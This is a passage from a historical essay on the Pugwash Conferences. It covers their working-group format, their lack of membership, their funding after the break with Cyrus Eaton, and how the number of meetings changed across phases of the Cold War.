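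**Working groups.** The 64 participants, from 24 countries, met in the city's art gallery with 14 observers, including Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor. The participants split into five working groups, a format that had become routine in 1961. The groups covered general disarmament, the spread of nuclear weapons, nuclear-free zones, the role of non-aligned countries, and the test ban. The group on general disarmament suggested putting control posts at transport centres in Central Europe to warn of a surprise attack, and having officers from each side live with the other side's troops. At Pugwash conferences, the working groups reported back to everyone in a plenary session. The Munich papers described reading these reports aloud as a waste of time, but the practice continued because people from other groups often made valuable comments.

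**Confidentiality.** Participants could use what they heard but not say who said it, a practice now called the Chatham House rule. This kept names out of the newspapers but gave less protection from governments, since the communist delegates had to report to theirs.

**Leisure.** The organisers planned the free time too. They set aside small rooms for private talks and arranged banquets, picnics, concerts and walks. The programme in Pugwash's *Nineteenth Conference, Sochi, USSR* (1969) leaves one session free among the plenaries and working groups. Rotblat thought new ideas came up over meals or during a swim in the sea. One of his examples, from Dubrovnik, was a scheme for policing a ban on underground tests. Each side would have a fixed number of inspections a year, perhaps three, and could demand an extra one by depositing a large sum, say $100 million, which it would forfeit if its suspicion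 proved unjustified.

The Continuing Committee met again on the last two days and issued a press statement under its own name, summarising the working groups' proposals. Working group reports carried less authority. Pugwash (1981) later described them in a newsletter as the views of the individuals at a particular meeting.

A *New Scientist* columnist writing as Geminus found nothing original in the Dubrovnik statement. He argued that institutes all over the world were now studying disarmament professionally, and that Pugwash had become more valuable as a channel between East and West than as a source of ideas. Rotblat replied that public statements were hardly a fair measure of private conferences, and that the professional institutes were all in either the East or the West. I think both were right. The Munich papers later acknowledged that the statements took great effort to draft and got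 hardly any publicity. This was not a serious problem, since Pugwash did not depend on publicity for its money or its invitations.

The format has changed little. Pugwash's *Conference Program* (2025) for its November meeting in Hiroshima lists working groups in parallel, closed sessions and an evening discussion with the national groups. The Council again issued a statement afterwards, referring readers to the working groups' reports for concrete recommendations (Pugwash, 2025).

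### Science as a common language

The founders extended Russell's idea about scientific detachment by arguing that scientists everywhere share a language, because they learn the same methods and already cooperate across borders. The 1958 conference in Austria included this argument in the Vienna Declaration, which said that scientists of different nationalities "easily find a common basis of understanding" despite their political differences. Rotblat said that participants came "representing nobody but ourselves".

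Kraft and Sachse call these claims myths and think the leaders mostly knew it. Participants took up national positions at every conference, especially during crises. But the historians also consider the myths indispensable, because they gave scientists a reason to come, a reason to return after an angry meeting, and a way to present themselves to governments as objective.

Repeated private contact seems to have mattered more to trust within Pugwash than physics did, although the idea of a shared language probably helped bring people to the meetings. The founders were mostly physicists of about the same age and class who had built their careers in the 1930s and lived through the war, and some had known each other for decades. Their similar backgrounds could explain why they trusted each other, but then Pugwash should have had trouble as it brought in people from other backgrounds. Alfvén said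 in 1971 that a growing number of biologists and social scientists were taking an active part, and the meetings carried on.

### Why nobody could join

Pugwash has never had formal members. By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one conference, which made them "Pugwashites" but did not entitle them to another invitation.

Members would have expected a say in who attended the meetings. The Munich papers said that Pugwash should do more to educate the public but must not become a mass movement. Having no members may also have helped Western scientists, given what had happened to the atomic scientists in Washington. They could attend a conference without joining anything, which did not prevent suspicion but meant they had no membership to explain.

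The drawback was that few people had any obligation to Pugwash. In 1963 the committee suggested that every participant give $25 a year. In 1965 an appeal to all the Americans who had ever taken part raised $425, equal to 17 such gifts.

For similar reasons, the leaders repeatedly refused to register Pugwash as a non-governmental organisation. Opponents of registration said it would erode Pugwash's independence, interfere with its informal ways of working and slow its response to a crisis. Kaplan argued in 1976 that a larger and more rigid bureaucracy would adapt less well to a changing world. Pugwash registered with the United Nations in 1991. It still has no formal membership and holds closed sessions, so registration doesn't seem to have done the damage its opponents feared. They may have been right to worry during the Cold War, when any official status would have made people ask whose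 side Pugwash was on.

### What informality cost

The system concentrated power in a few people, nearly all men, who chose one another's guests. Women were rare on the Continuing Committee in the 1950s and 1960s. Of the 78 people listed as attending Dubrovnik, only Ruth Adams, an American observer, has a woman's title. The cover photograph of Kraft and Sachse (2020), *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, shows the British radiobiologist Patricia Lindop making notes at the second conference in 1958. By December 1976 the British chemist Dorothy Hodgkin sat on the Executive Committee, and the Munich papers included a proposal to use the co-opted Council seats partly to improve the balance of age and sex. Recruiting by personal recommendation had made the early circle close and trusting, but it also led Pugwash to overlook many people who could have replaced the founders.

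Secrecy also left Pugwash with thin records. The committee's minutes are often just a list of agenda points, with perhaps a line on what to do about each. Members preferred to discuss anything sensitive in person or by telephone, partly because they knew spies were interested in their meetings. As a result, Rotblat and a few others carried much of Pugwash's institutional knowledge in their heads. Secrecy also made it hard for Pugwash to show an outsider, such as a foundation considering a grant, what a conference had achieved.

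The leaders could quietly push people aside. They cut ties with Eaton, who had paid for the first meeting, when his friendliness towards the Soviet Union became an embarrassment. In the early 1960s, for different reasons, they also came to see Russell, Pauling and Szilard as troublesome, and all three became less involved. Russell's age and other commitments also reduced his involvement.

None of these was an open break. Russell received a standing ovation at the London conference in 1962. Szilard was at Dubrovnik the next year, and the newsletter that listed him there also congratulated Pauling on his Nobel Peace Prize. The leaders avoided a public quarrel and protected the reputation for neutrality they needed in both Washington and Moscow, but they did so by losing touch with three of their most independent-minded people. Because Pugwash had no members, nobody had to propose expelling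 them and win a vote.

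## Who paid for Pugwash?

Cyrus Eaton, who had made his fortune in coal, steel and railways, paid for nearly everything at first. He offered funding within days of the Manifesto, but Russell did not want a sponsor to choose the venue. The Greek shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, who wanted the meeting in Monte Carlo, had no more success. When Russell and Rotblat later accepted Eaton's offer, they insisted that the conference stay separate from the retreats he already ran at his lodge in Pugwash.

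*Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020) uses Rotblat's papers and the lodge's archive to trace what happened next. Eaton alone financed the first two conferences, at Pugwash in July 1957 and at Lac Beauport in Quebec the following March. The organisers found Austrian public money for the third, held in Austria in September 1958. About a dozen donors gave $24,000 for the Americans' travel, including $10,000 from Eaton. Eaton did not fund the fourth conference, at Baden, near Vienna, in July 1959, but he paid for the fifth, back at his lodge a month later.

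Eaton also lent Pugwash his office. His assistant Betty Royon, herself a millionaire, ran the conference secretariat with her own staff and, in 1958 and 1959, with Patricia Lindop. At Lac Beauport they worked nights, processing nearly 1,000 pages, so that everyone had a record of each day's discussion the next morning. Royon's staff also compiled the proceedings, posted them to heads of government and sent a questionnaire to 35,000 scientists. The scientists had no such help at Baden, and Rotblat thought the meeting there was less effective than the earlier ones, probably because of poor organisation.

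### The break with Eaton

Eaton's Soviet contacts began in 1955, when the State Department asked him to receive two Soviet delegations. He showed one of them, a group of farm officials, his prize cattle. He believed that Russians who saw American homes and cars would want the same for themselves and lose interest in war.

By 1958 Eaton was conducting something like his own foreign policy. He visited Khrushchev in Moscow on his way to the Austrian conference, and told American television viewers that their government spied on its citizens more extensively than the Gestapo had. In May 1960 Khrushchev broke off a summit with Eisenhower in Paris, then spent twenty minutes at the airport chatting with Eaton and his wife in front of the cameras. That July Eaton accepted the Lenin Peace Prize at Pugwash before about 5,000 people. In his speech he mentioned more than 20 conferences held under the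 Pugwash name, of which only five were the scientists' own.

The American members of the Continuing Committee had worried about this confusion since 1957. Rabinowitch complained that Eaton's publicity made the scientists look like his puppets, and thought it put off other American sponsors. Aleksandr Topchiev, a Soviet member, was calmer. He thought a good press officer could correct the wrong impressions, and pointed out that there would have been no meetings without Eaton.

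In June 1960 the committee agreed to reduce Eaton's role quietly. Powell wanted to avoid a formal break because its members all feared what Eaton could do through his friends in the press and government. They also decided to replace Royon, and for the coming conference in Moscow they gave her job to Pavlichenko, the Soviet interpreter, whom Sachse identifies as a KGB man. He was an odd choice for a committee trying to protect Pugwash from suspicions of communism, but Moscow was the host and could supply a secretariat.

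The Americans stopped being discreet that September, when a news agency quoted Eaton on where "his" scientists would meet next and why. A presidential election campaign was under way, and several Americans had already pulled out of the Moscow conference. Rabinowitch, the geochemist Harrison Brown and the geneticist Bentley Glass published a letter in the October issue of the *Bulletin*, which Rabinowitch edited. They acknowledged that Eaton had funded three conferences in Canada and helped with one in Austria, but said he had not started the conferences or influenced their content. He could come to future conferences only as a guest, and Pugwash would not take his money.

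Sachse agrees with Topchiev that Pugwash would not have existed without Eaton, but argues that it could reach officials in Washington only on the terms the Americans insisted on in 1960. In 1957 the scientists had no other sponsor they were willing to accept. By 1960 Austria had helped pay for a large conference and the Soviets were offering to host another, so although losing Eaton was expensive, Pugwash could continue without him.

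The Americans also wanted to drop the name "Pugwash" but failed. The press officer, Wayland Young, tried "Conferences on Science and World Affairs" instead, and in 1962 the committee decided to use both names.

They still accepted some of Eaton's money. The historian Paul Rubinson, in a chapter of Kraft and Sachse's volume, reports that the American group's funds in September 1962 included $1,200 from Eaton. His wife gave $500 in 1963. In 1967 an official of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences asked whether Eaton was one of the "untouchables" and then requested $10,000 from him for the Ronneby conference.

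### Hosts, dues and free labour

After the break, no single sponsor replaced Eaton. The host country's academy of science or government paid much of the cost of each conference, and the national groups paid for travel and sent dues to the London office.

Scientists with other jobs did most of the administration. Rotblat worked at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, Feld was a professor at MIT, and Kaplan was a senior figure at the World Health Organization. Their employers in effect subsidised Pugwash, although this never appeared in its budgets.

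Rubinson worked through Feld's papers and found the following figures for the American group. A dollar then bought roughly what ten dollars buy now.

| Date | Money raised or in hand | Spending and commitments |
|---|---|---|
| September 1962 | $35,805 in hand | |
| 1963 | "Practically no funds" in June | Estimated need of $50,000 |
| 1964 | $21,000 raised | About $20,500 spent |
| October 1965 | $27,794 raised so far | $15,376 spent, with $26,450 still to pay |
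| March 1966 | $45,000 in hand | |
| September 1966 | | $18,000 for travel, $2,000 for the London office, $2,000 for administration |
| 1970 | $20,000 from the Ford Foundation, plus a smaller foundation's grant | $20,000 for travel, $10,000 for the London office, and a $4,000 deficit from 1969 |
| 1972 | "Just barely solvent" | |

The money came in small amounts. In 1962 the Danforth Foundation gave $5,000, the Edgar Stern Fund $3,000, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace $2,500. The Christopher Reynolds Foundation gave $2,000 and later pledged $5,000 a year. Former participants usually gave between $25 and $100 each. Ford became the largest regular donor in the mid-1960s, at one point giving about $20,000 a year.

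The London office fared worse, because it depended on what the national groups had left over. In 1964 the American group sent $3,900, less than half the $8,000 it had hoped to give. The Soviet Academy of Sciences sent $3,000 in Western currency and a credit for 5,000 rubles, most of which Rotblat could not use. At the official exchange rate the Soviets had given about twice as much as the Americans, but Rotblat could freely spend only $6,900 of the combined total.

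### Did fear of communism scare off donors?

Cutting off Eaton did not satisfy anti-communists in Congress. In 1961 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, chaired by Connecticut Democrat Thomas Dodd, published a staff report on the conferences. The report described the American participants as dupes of Soviet propaganda and criticised Pugwash for its ties to Eaton.

Two years later Feld's committee set out to raise $200,000 and approached about thirty foundations. Fifteen approaches failed. Brown wrote in 1964 that the larger foundations were "jittery and reluctant to help", and in 1967 the physicist Richard Garwin wondered why Pugwash was so "unloved" in the United States that it struggled to raise a few thousand dollars. Rubinson thinks anti-communism at least partly explains its poor reputation there.

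Fear of controversy could plausibly have put donors off, but the evidence that it lost Pugwash grants is fairly thin. Brown was writing to a possible donor, Agnes Meyer, and had good reason to blame other people's fear. She gave $2,500 to the *Bulletin* instead, which a donor afraid of controversial scientists would probably have avoided too. Foundations that refused gave ordinary reasons: Rockefeller did not fund conferences, Sloan had other priorities, and Falk had already committed its money. They might have said the same if they were frightened, but in 1965 Feld gave a different explanation, that most of his old supporters were now giving to civil rights. Ford's large grants also began at about the time that the State Department was most annoyed with Pugwash, so at least one big foundation was willing to take the risk.

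Fear of being refused probably did more to limit what Pugwash asked for. In 1966 a colleague of Feld's at MIT suggested a study group of American and Chinese scientists. Feld liked the idea but expected the government to oppose it, and thought this would rule out money from Ford or Rockefeller.

American government money could be just as embarrassing. In February 1967 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had secretly funded a wide range of American organisations, often through foundations. Feld assured his colleagues that Pugwash had received none of it. He joked that the CIA must have thought Pugwash "either too unreliable or too ineffectual for support", since its front foundations had turned Pugwash down. Rabinowitch was less certain. He recalled that Pugwash might have received $3,500 from the Kaplan Fund, which had passed on CIA money, though it may have started doing so only later.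 Pauling claimed that Pugwash had taken $100,000 from the CIA in 1961, but he had no evidence.

### Did it help to be cheap?

Low fixed costs made it easier for Pugwash to survive a bad year. Between April 1963 and May 1964 the American group spent about $11,000 of its $17,666 on travel. It could cut travel spending by sending fewer people, whereas an organisation with a large staff has to pay salaries every month. When money was very short, Feld could also "squeak through" by delaying the payment to London. This passed the shortage on to Rotblat, whose office had no tax exemption and was already in serious financial trouble. He could carry on partly because he did not depend on Pugwash for a living.

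Having several donors also made it easier to refuse one. In 1960 Ford Foundation representatives told the Americans that they would have to replace their leaders, meaning Rabinowitch, with "reliable" people such as Paul Doty. The group kept Rabinowitch, and Ford still helped pay for the 1961 conferences at Stowe, Vermont. In 1965 the State Department considered withdrawing funds if Pugwash meetings kept producing anti-Western statements. Losing that money would have hurt Pugwash but would not have closed it.

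This protection weakened as Ford's share grew. When the Ford grant was about to expire in 1972, Feld warned that the group had no spare money for any new activity. An appeal to friends of Pugwash brought in six gifts totalling $270.

Pugwash's small budget also limited who could take part and who could lead. Feld wanted $10,000 for travel to the 1965 conference in Addis Ababa, much of it for African, Asian and Latin American scientists who could not otherwise come. Leading Pugwash was practical mainly for people with secure jobs and tolerant employers, which favoured senior scientists. Feld also spent a growing part of his time writing to foundations, many of which turned him down.

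Depending on hosts also caused political problems. In September 1960 Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor who would soon advise President Kennedy, told the Continuing Committee that Americans were afraid to attend the Moscow conference because Soviet support for it was so obvious. A conference funded by a Western government might have raised fewer suspicions in Washington, but Pugwash could not choose its hosts on that basis alone.

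Pugwash had little cash, but academies, governments and universities paid for the expensive parts of its work. Its low costs can't fully explain why it survived in good health, because the Federation of American Scientists had similarly little cash and was even cheaper to run, yet spent two decades doing little more than staying open.

### Offices and appeals since the Cold War

Pugwash later became a more permanent organisation, but it stayed small. In the early 2000s it had four small offices, in Rome, London, Geneva and Washington, according to the encyclopedia entry *Pugwash Conferences*. In 2013 the British group had three employees, including project staff, and two of the three were part-time. It also had a charitable trust to raise its money (British Pugwash, 2013). Its present charity had seven trustees in 2022 and paid nobody more than £60,000, according to the Charity Commission's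 *Joseph Rotblat Memorial Trust*.

The international office has recently hired a programme coordinator, and Pugwash has announced its first Pugwash-Carnegie Fellow for Science and Security. The fellowship's title suggests a Carnegie foundation is paying for the post.

In its charter of April 2026, Pugwash lists its sources of support as contributions from national and regional groups, grants from governments and foundations, individual donations, and in-kind help from academic and research institutions. These are much the same sources that replaced Eaton in the 1960s. The main addition is a separate foundation in Geneva, which helps with fundraising and is meant to secure Pugwash's finances in the long term. The charter contains no figures, so it is hard to judge how secure the finances are, or whether one donor now matters as much as Ford once did. Pugwash also asks the public for donations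 on its website.

Some Pugwash affiliates are still short of money. British Pugwash (2026) reported that PeaceJam UK, a youth education programme linked to the British group, failed to win some of the grants it applied for in 2025 and had to scale back its two main programmes slightly. Pugwash itself still brought 180 people from 40 countries to Hiroshima that November.

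## How did Pugwash fare as attention to nuclear war rose and fell?

Pugwash met more often in each phase of the Cold War than in the one before, whether public alarm was growing or fading. It held only three meetings in 1962 and 1963 combined, the years of the Cuban missile crisis and the test ban, but ten in 1990, when nuclear war between the superpowers seemed very unlikely.

The counts below come from *Participants in the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs meetings, 1957–2007* (Butcher, Milne and Vaughn, 2007). It numbers the meetings that the international organisation ran itself and leaves out those of the national groups.

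| Period | Meetings | Per year | Attendance at some of them | First-timers (sample) | Doomsday Clock, minutes to midnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban years, July 1957 to 1963 | 16, including 11 full conferences | 2.5 | 22 people from 10 countries (Pugwash, 1957); 64 from 24 (Dubrovnik, 1963) | Not applicable | 2, then 7 (1960), 12 (1963) |
| Middle and late 1960s, 1964 to 1969 | 30, including 8 full conferences | 5.0 | About 200 from over 40 countries (Ronneby, 1967) | 22 of 27 | 12, then 7 (1968), 10 (1969) |
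| Détente, 1970 to 1978 | 46, including 9 full conferences | 5.1 | 223 from 47 countries (Munich, 1977) | 48 of 64 | 10, then 12 (1972), 9 (1974) |
| Alarm, 1979 to 1986 | 51, including 8 full conferences | 6.4 | 133 people (Banff, 1981) | 24 of 39 | 9, then 7 (1980), 4 (1981), 3 (1984) |
| Thaw, 1987 to 1991 | 42, including 5 full conferences | 8.4 | About 100 people (Gmunden, 1987) | 28 of 45 | 3, then 6 (1988), 10 (1990), 17 (1991) |

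Full conferences settled at about one a year, and all the growth came from study groups, symposia and workshops of around 30 people.

The attendance figures are hard to compare because Ronneby, Munich and Gmunden were all five-yearly conferences, which were usually larger. The sharp drop at Gmunden reflects a change in who was invited, not a collapse. Pugwash used to invite everyone who had attended a previous conference to the five-yearly ones. By 1987 that group had grown too large, so Pugwash invited only those who had attended at least two, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pugwash at Thirty* (1987).

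First-timers are people who had never been to a listed meeting before the period in question. Among participants with surnames from Ab to Av, their share fell from about 80% in the late 1960s to just over 60% in the 1980s. Some fall was inevitable as the number of past participants grew. The sample is also small and contains many Arabic and West African names, and a third of its first-timers in the 1970s first came to one of two meetings, in Cairo and in Cape Coast, Ghana. Still, most people at Pugwash meetings in every period seem to have been first-timers.

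The Doomsday Clock shows the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' estimate of how close the world is to catastrophe, represented by midnight. It is a rough guide to alarm, since the hands stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis, and Rabinowitch, one of Pugwash's leaders, set them until 1973. Street protest is a better sign of what the public was thinking about. Large protests over nuclear testing around 1960 were followed by a long lull, then by much larger protests over new missiles in the early 1980s.

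### Stowe and Cuba

Pugwash held its seventh and eighth conferences in Stowe, Vermont, in September 1961. East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall the month before, and the Soviet Union had just resumed nuclear testing after nearly three years in which neither superpower had tested a bomb.

Russell had cancelled the first meeting in 1956 because of Suez and Hungary, but in 1961 the scientists met anyway. By then Pugwash had already held six conferences, and the Americans were hosting in return for the Soviets' hospitality in Moscow ten months earlier.

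A chapter of Kraft's *From Dissent to Diplomacy* (2022) describes Stowe as "two contrasting conferences", the first on international cooperation in science and the second on disarmament and world security. The order probably helped, because the scientists could start with a subject they largely agreed on before discussing the one that divided their governments.

Pugwash did not meet more often in response to the tension. The European Pugwash Group met in Geneva that October, and the next numbered meeting was ten months later, in Cambridge. After the London conference of September 1962 there was no numbered meeting for a year, so the Cuban missile crisis fell in one of the longest gaps in the series. British Pugwash still counts the crisis among the movement's successes, because American and Soviet scientists who knew each other through Pugwash served as an unofficial channel between their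 governments. If so, Pugwash was useful during the missile crisis because of meetings it had already held.

### Germany, Vietnam and the crisis of 1967

The test ban removed the danger that had done most to prompt Pugwash's founding, but the number of meetings then rose from one in 1963 to six in 1965. Kraft explains that after the ban, official disarmament talks turned to Central Europe, nuclear-weapon-free zones and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. European scientists had for years wanted Pugwash to discuss Central Europe.

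They worked through a new study group on European security. Kraft dates it to 1965, but Butcher and colleagues list its first meeting in Geneva in April 1964. Kraft also finds that the European Pugwash Group met for the last time that month. These were probably the same meeting, at which the old group became the new one. The study group met nine times by May 1968, and another on biological warfare met six times between 1965 and 1969. Together, the two groups held half of all the meetings in the period.

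West Germany treated recognition of the East German state as an unfriendly act, and because of its allies' travel restrictions, East German scientists could rarely attend meetings in NATO countries. That may be why the study group held eight of its nine meetings in neutral or communist countries. The exception was the February 1968 meeting in Kiel, West Germany.

Bringing the two Germanies together did not bring their positions closer. Pugwash's January 1967 newsletter summarizes papers from the conference at Sopot, Poland, the previous September. H. Krüger and A. Kolesnyk, from East Germany, demanded that West Germany stop claiming to speak for all Germans. Two British participants, B. H. Flowers and J. K. Wright, rejected the Rapacki Plan, a Polish proposal to remove nuclear weapons from Central Europe, because NATO relied on those weapons to deter an attack. They also had doubts about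 a milder plan to freeze the number of warheads there, since nobody knew how to verify a freeze. Betty Lall, an American, more inventively suggested that the United Nations admit Germany and give each half of the country half a vote, so that the two would cancel out whenever they disagreed.

Vietnam was a greater threat to Pugwash because one of the superpowers was fighting there. At Sopot, the Soviet participant V. Y. Aboltin accused the United States of drawing the world into a thermonuclear war. His colleague M. M. Dubinin called American use of chemicals in Vietnam a form of mass killing and wanted Pugwash to censure it. Pugwash's leaders could not easily do so without confirming the suspicion in Washington that the organization was a Soviet front. If they did nothing, they risked looking indifferent to a war that many participants, not only the Soviets, opposed.

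Aboltin's paper also shows why the meetings could go on. After several paragraphs of accusation, he argued that a ban on underground tests and an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons could not wait for better relations. Feld had brought a proposal on nonproliferation, under which the nuclear powers would promise never to use nuclear weapons against countries that gave them up. The two men could discuss the proposal even though they disagreed completely about Vietnam.

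In 1967 some Pugwash scientists tried to help end the Vietnam War. French, Soviet, British and American experts met, with Kissinger present, and prepared for a secret contact with North Vietnam, according to British Pugwash. Two Frenchmen, the biologist Herbert Marcovich and Raymond Aubrac, who knew Ho Chi Minh, then carried messages to Hanoi. The attempt failed, and the war went on for years.

None of the four numbered meetings of 1967 fits this description. Two were on European security, one was on biological warfare, and the fourth was the Ronneby conference. Aubrac first appears in the list of participants in September 1968. The count therefore does not include the most ambitious thing Pugwash scientists did in 1967.

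Participants at Ronneby voted for smaller meetings, and the plan was to hold more of them. Feld wrote to the Americans that the central office's budget, then $10,000 to $15,000 a year, would have to grow about fourfold. In the same letter he reported that the two foundation grants that had funded most of the American group's budget had run out. The push for more meetings came from participants, who hoped to find the money, rather than from donors.

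Kraft also asks, in a chapter title, whether European security was "a step too far" for Pugwash. Participants certainly found it hardest to stop speaking for their governments on this subject. But the arguments of 1967 did not end the study group, which met twice more after Ronneby.

### After the invasion of Czechoslovakia

Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968. Few countries had done more for Pugwash, which had held five meetings there since 1964. In 1967 the Czech group had also offered to host a small meeting every year, mainly on European security.

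The annual conference went ahead in Nice the next month, alongside a symposium on scientific cooperation in Europe. In May 1969 Pugwash even returned to the Czech spa town of Mariánské Lázně for two more meetings. It then held no numbered meetings in Czechoslovakia for almost nineteen years, until one in Prague in April 1988. The study group on European security did not meet under that name after May 1968, although symposia in Poland, Finland and elsewhere covered the same problems.

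The invasion and the purge of Czech institutions that followed are the obvious explanation for the long absence, though the dates alone don't prove it. The Czech group survived, and in January 1978 the Pugwash newsletter printed the group's report on the previous five years. It had 17 members, all leading scholars, and the Academy of Sciences paid its costs. The group had once set part of the agenda, but its main task was now to prepare Czech participants for meetings abroad, and it had sent people to every annual conference.

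This was a real loss, but other hosts could make up for it. Pugwash met in Denmark, the Soviet Union and Poland in the last four months of 1969.

### Détente and the overcrowded calendar

Relations between the superpowers improved in the early 1970s, and the public largely stopped worrying about nuclear war. Pugwash held only two meetings in 1972 and three in 1973, but held seven in 1976 and nine in 1978. It held no annual conference in 1975, the only such year between 1957 and 1991, because the twenty-fifth conference took place in Madras in January 1976.

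Many of the additional meetings were about development, energy or other subjects not closely related to nuclear war. Others began long technical projects, such as a workshop on chemical weapons that first met in Helsinki in 1974 and had held six sessions by the end of 1978. Experts could continue such work year after year without any public interest.

By 1978, the busiest year of the decade, the leaders thought they had taken on too much. Munich had been the largest Pugwash conference so far, and it had approved a programme that Kaplan called a heavy burden on a very small secretariat. The Executive Committee admitted that some papers brought to meetings were not original, brief or good enough. It was also having particular trouble finding strong participants for that year's schedule.

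The committee also disagreed about what Pugwash was for. At the turn of 1979, according to Pugwash, it could not settle how much weight to give development relative to arms control, or how far Pugwash should "go public". The second question was still open in May 1981, when a symposium in Rehovot, Israel, discussed the future of Pugwash. Rotblat's contributions, which Pugwash published that July, included the paper "Should Pugwash go Public?" By then huge crowds were about to march against nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and other organisations were already recruiting the people who wanted to act.

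### The missile years

On 12 December 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate over them. Pugwash's Executive Committee met four days later and called a workshop on the crisis. It opened in Geneva on 19 January with 33 people from 19 countries, a turnout Pugwash considered remarkable at such short notice. No other meeting on the list seems to have been such a direct response to events.

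Pugwash had held fourteen workshops on nuclear forces by the end of 1986, all in Geneva, where American and Soviet officials were also negotiating. Participants discussed how to halt and reverse the build-up and recommended that both sides stop deploying the weapons while talks continued, a call Pugwash repeated in April 1982.

Attendance hardly changed, with between 31 and 42 people at each of the nine workshops from December 1982 to June 1987, according to figures printed by the Federation of American Scientists. In November 1983 the Soviet negotiators walked out of the official talks on these missiles. Pugwash held its workshop less than three weeks later with 40 people from 16 countries, and 42 came to the next one in June 1984. This was a good result for an organisation that wanted to keep the two sides talking when their governments would not.

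Tension also made the work harder. In January 1982 Pugwash published a protest by its Dutch group after officials refused visas to Soviet colleagues. That August the five-yearly conference met in Warsaw, eight months after Poland's government imposed martial law. Pugwash (1982) called the conference "bruising but necessary" in a letter to the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson, and complained of a "malicious" article by Flora Lewis in the *New York Times*.

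The conference produced a declaration on the dangers of nuclear war, supported by 97 Nobel laureates. The Committee on Disarmament's *Letter dated 8 September 1982 from the Permanent Representative* (1982) records that Poland's ambassador asked for it to be circulated as an official document. The declaration reached the relevant diplomats, but its sponsor was a government that had just jailed its opponents.

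### Rivals and the thaw

Preventing nuclear war was now a popular cause, and Pugwash was one of many organisations working on it. The physicians' federation attracted far more members and publicity than Pugwash did. Soviet scientists had their own committee against nuclear war, led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, and American groups could deal with it without going through Pugwash.

Pugwash's conferences did not draw noticeably more new people in these years. About 430 people had attended at least one conference by 1967 and 1,150 had by 1987, or roughly 43 newcomers a year in the first decade and 36 a year in the next two. Pugwash still chose its guests, so members of the public alarmed about nuclear war in the 1980s could not attend uninvited. Symposia and workshops did bring in more people. Some 1,000 people had attended a symposium by 1987, and two-thirds of them were new to Pugwash.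 The Canadian Pugwash Group must have been counting people like these when it wrote, on the twenty-fifth anniversary, of a movement of 2,000 scientists from 75 countries.

Two assessments from 1987 disagree about how well Pugwash was doing. Barnaby, in *The Pugwash Conference Turns 30*, argued that most international institutions do their job well for ten to fifteen years and then linger, and that Pugwash had already begun to fade. He thought its failure to attract young scientists would be fatal. The Federation of American Scientists found it "alive and well", with good people in charge of the American and Soviet groups and useful work being done on chemical and conventional weapons.

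Neither was a fully detached observer. Barnaby was a former director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which had taken over some of Pugwash's work on biological weapons. The federation had a joint disarmament project with Velikhov's committee and was boasting of its influence in Moscow. But the federation's director, Jeremy Stone, who attended the Gmunden conference, reported that some key leaders now found the annual conference the least interesting part of Pugwash, and that papers ranged "from worthless to splendid". Kaplan himself listed the usual criticisms at Gmunden, including that Pugwash was elitist and ageing, and that other peace organisations had made it redundant.

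Stone also saw a problem with Pugwash's case to donors. Pugwash had always claimed to be most useful in bad times, when few others could still talk to the Soviets. But in 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was talking to almost everyone. Pugwash's leaders began to argue instead that they could get things done in good times.

The thaw also gave Pugwash better Soviet colleagues. M. A. Markov, who had led the Soviet group for more than fifteen years, resigned a few days before the conference, citing his health and his disappointment. Many Western participants thought the Soviets had been treating the job as a sinecure. His successor, the chemist Vitaly Goldansky, came from Velikhov's committee, which had looked like a rival to Pugwash. People from that committee now ran one of Pugwash's two most important national groups.

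Barnaby's forecast was wrong about Pugwash's activity, at least in the short run. Pugwash held six meetings in 1987 and then eight to ten a year until 1991. These counts exclude two meetings that Butcher and colleagues gave a letter instead of a separate number.

### Attention, relations between the superpowers, or neither?

The total number of meetings did not follow the rise and fall of public attention. Pugwash was quiet in 1962, when attention was high, and busy in 1978, when it was low. The increase in meetings in the early 1980s began before the largest protests. Pugwash had no members and few public donations to lose, so it was sheltered from swings in public mood, but it also gained little when the mood turned in its favor.

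The number of meetings peaked during the thaw, so bad relations between the superpowers do not explain the total either. But they do help explain what the meetings were about. Pugwash held two workshops a year on nuclear forces from 1980 to 1986, then about one a year from 1987 to 1991, once the superpowers were agreeing to destroy the missiles the workshops had discussed. An increase in meetings on other subjects more than made up for the drop.

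The number of meetings depended more on what Pugwash's leaders and hosts decided than on attention to nuclear war. Participants voted for more small meetings in 1967 and approved a heavier programme in 1977, and the number rose after both decisions. In 1962, 1967, 1972 and 1977, Pugwash held fewer meetings than in the year before because organising its five-yearly conference took so much effort.

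A count of meetings is a crude measure because it gives a workshop for 30 people the same weight as a conference for 200. The federation's averages of about 100 people at a conference and 30 at anything smaller imply that Pugwash filled roughly 220 places a year in the 1970s, 260 in the years of alarm and 320 in the thaw. Attendance therefore grew more slowly than the number of meetings.

The count also leaves out meetings such as a regional conference in Melbourne in January 1967, which brought together 26 scientists from nine countries, and a one-day symposium on fast breeder reactors that the British group organised in 1976. The symposium drew 350 people, more than any international conference up to then. The totals don't distinguish newcomers from regulars either. About half of those who had been to a conference by 1987 had been only once, while 70 people had been to ten or more meetings.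 If those 70 had stopped coming, the number of meetings might have stayed steady for years while Pugwash lost most of its contacts and experience.

Pugwash received so little press coverage that the loss would not have shown up there. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) point out in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that few people had heard of Pugwash before it won the Nobel Peace Prize, partly because it often worked without publicity.

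### Did the treaties weaken Pugwash?

Pugwash wanted arms control treaties, but each one also removed a reason to attend its meetings. Kraft and Sachse consider it an open question whether the 1963 test ban and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty weakened the organisation, and they call for more research on how it responded to détente.

Pugwash did not generally hold fewer meetings after arms control treaties. The number rose sharply after the test ban and again after the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and barely changed after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The one slump came in 1972 and 1973, around the time of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty may not have been the cause, because Pugwash was also preparing its Oxford conference and the American group was barely solvent.

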